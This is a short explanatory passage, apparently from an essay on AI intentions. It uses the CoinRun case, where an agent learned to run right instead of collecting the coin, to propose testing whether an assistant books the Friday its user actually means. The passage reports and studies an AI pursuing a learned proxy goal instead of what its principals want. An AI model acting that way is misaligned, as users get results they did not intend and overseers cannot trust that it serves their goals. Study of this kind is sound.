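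The same method can test whether an assistant is trying to do what its operator wants *de dicto*. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. One AI system trained on the game learned to run to the right, and it kept going to the end even when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues infer that it had never intended to get the coin. An assistant whose users nearly always mean the later Friday might similarly have learned to book the later Friday, and nobody would notice the difference until someone meant the nearer one. To find out, we would need to give it a user who clearly means the nearer Friday and see which one it books.
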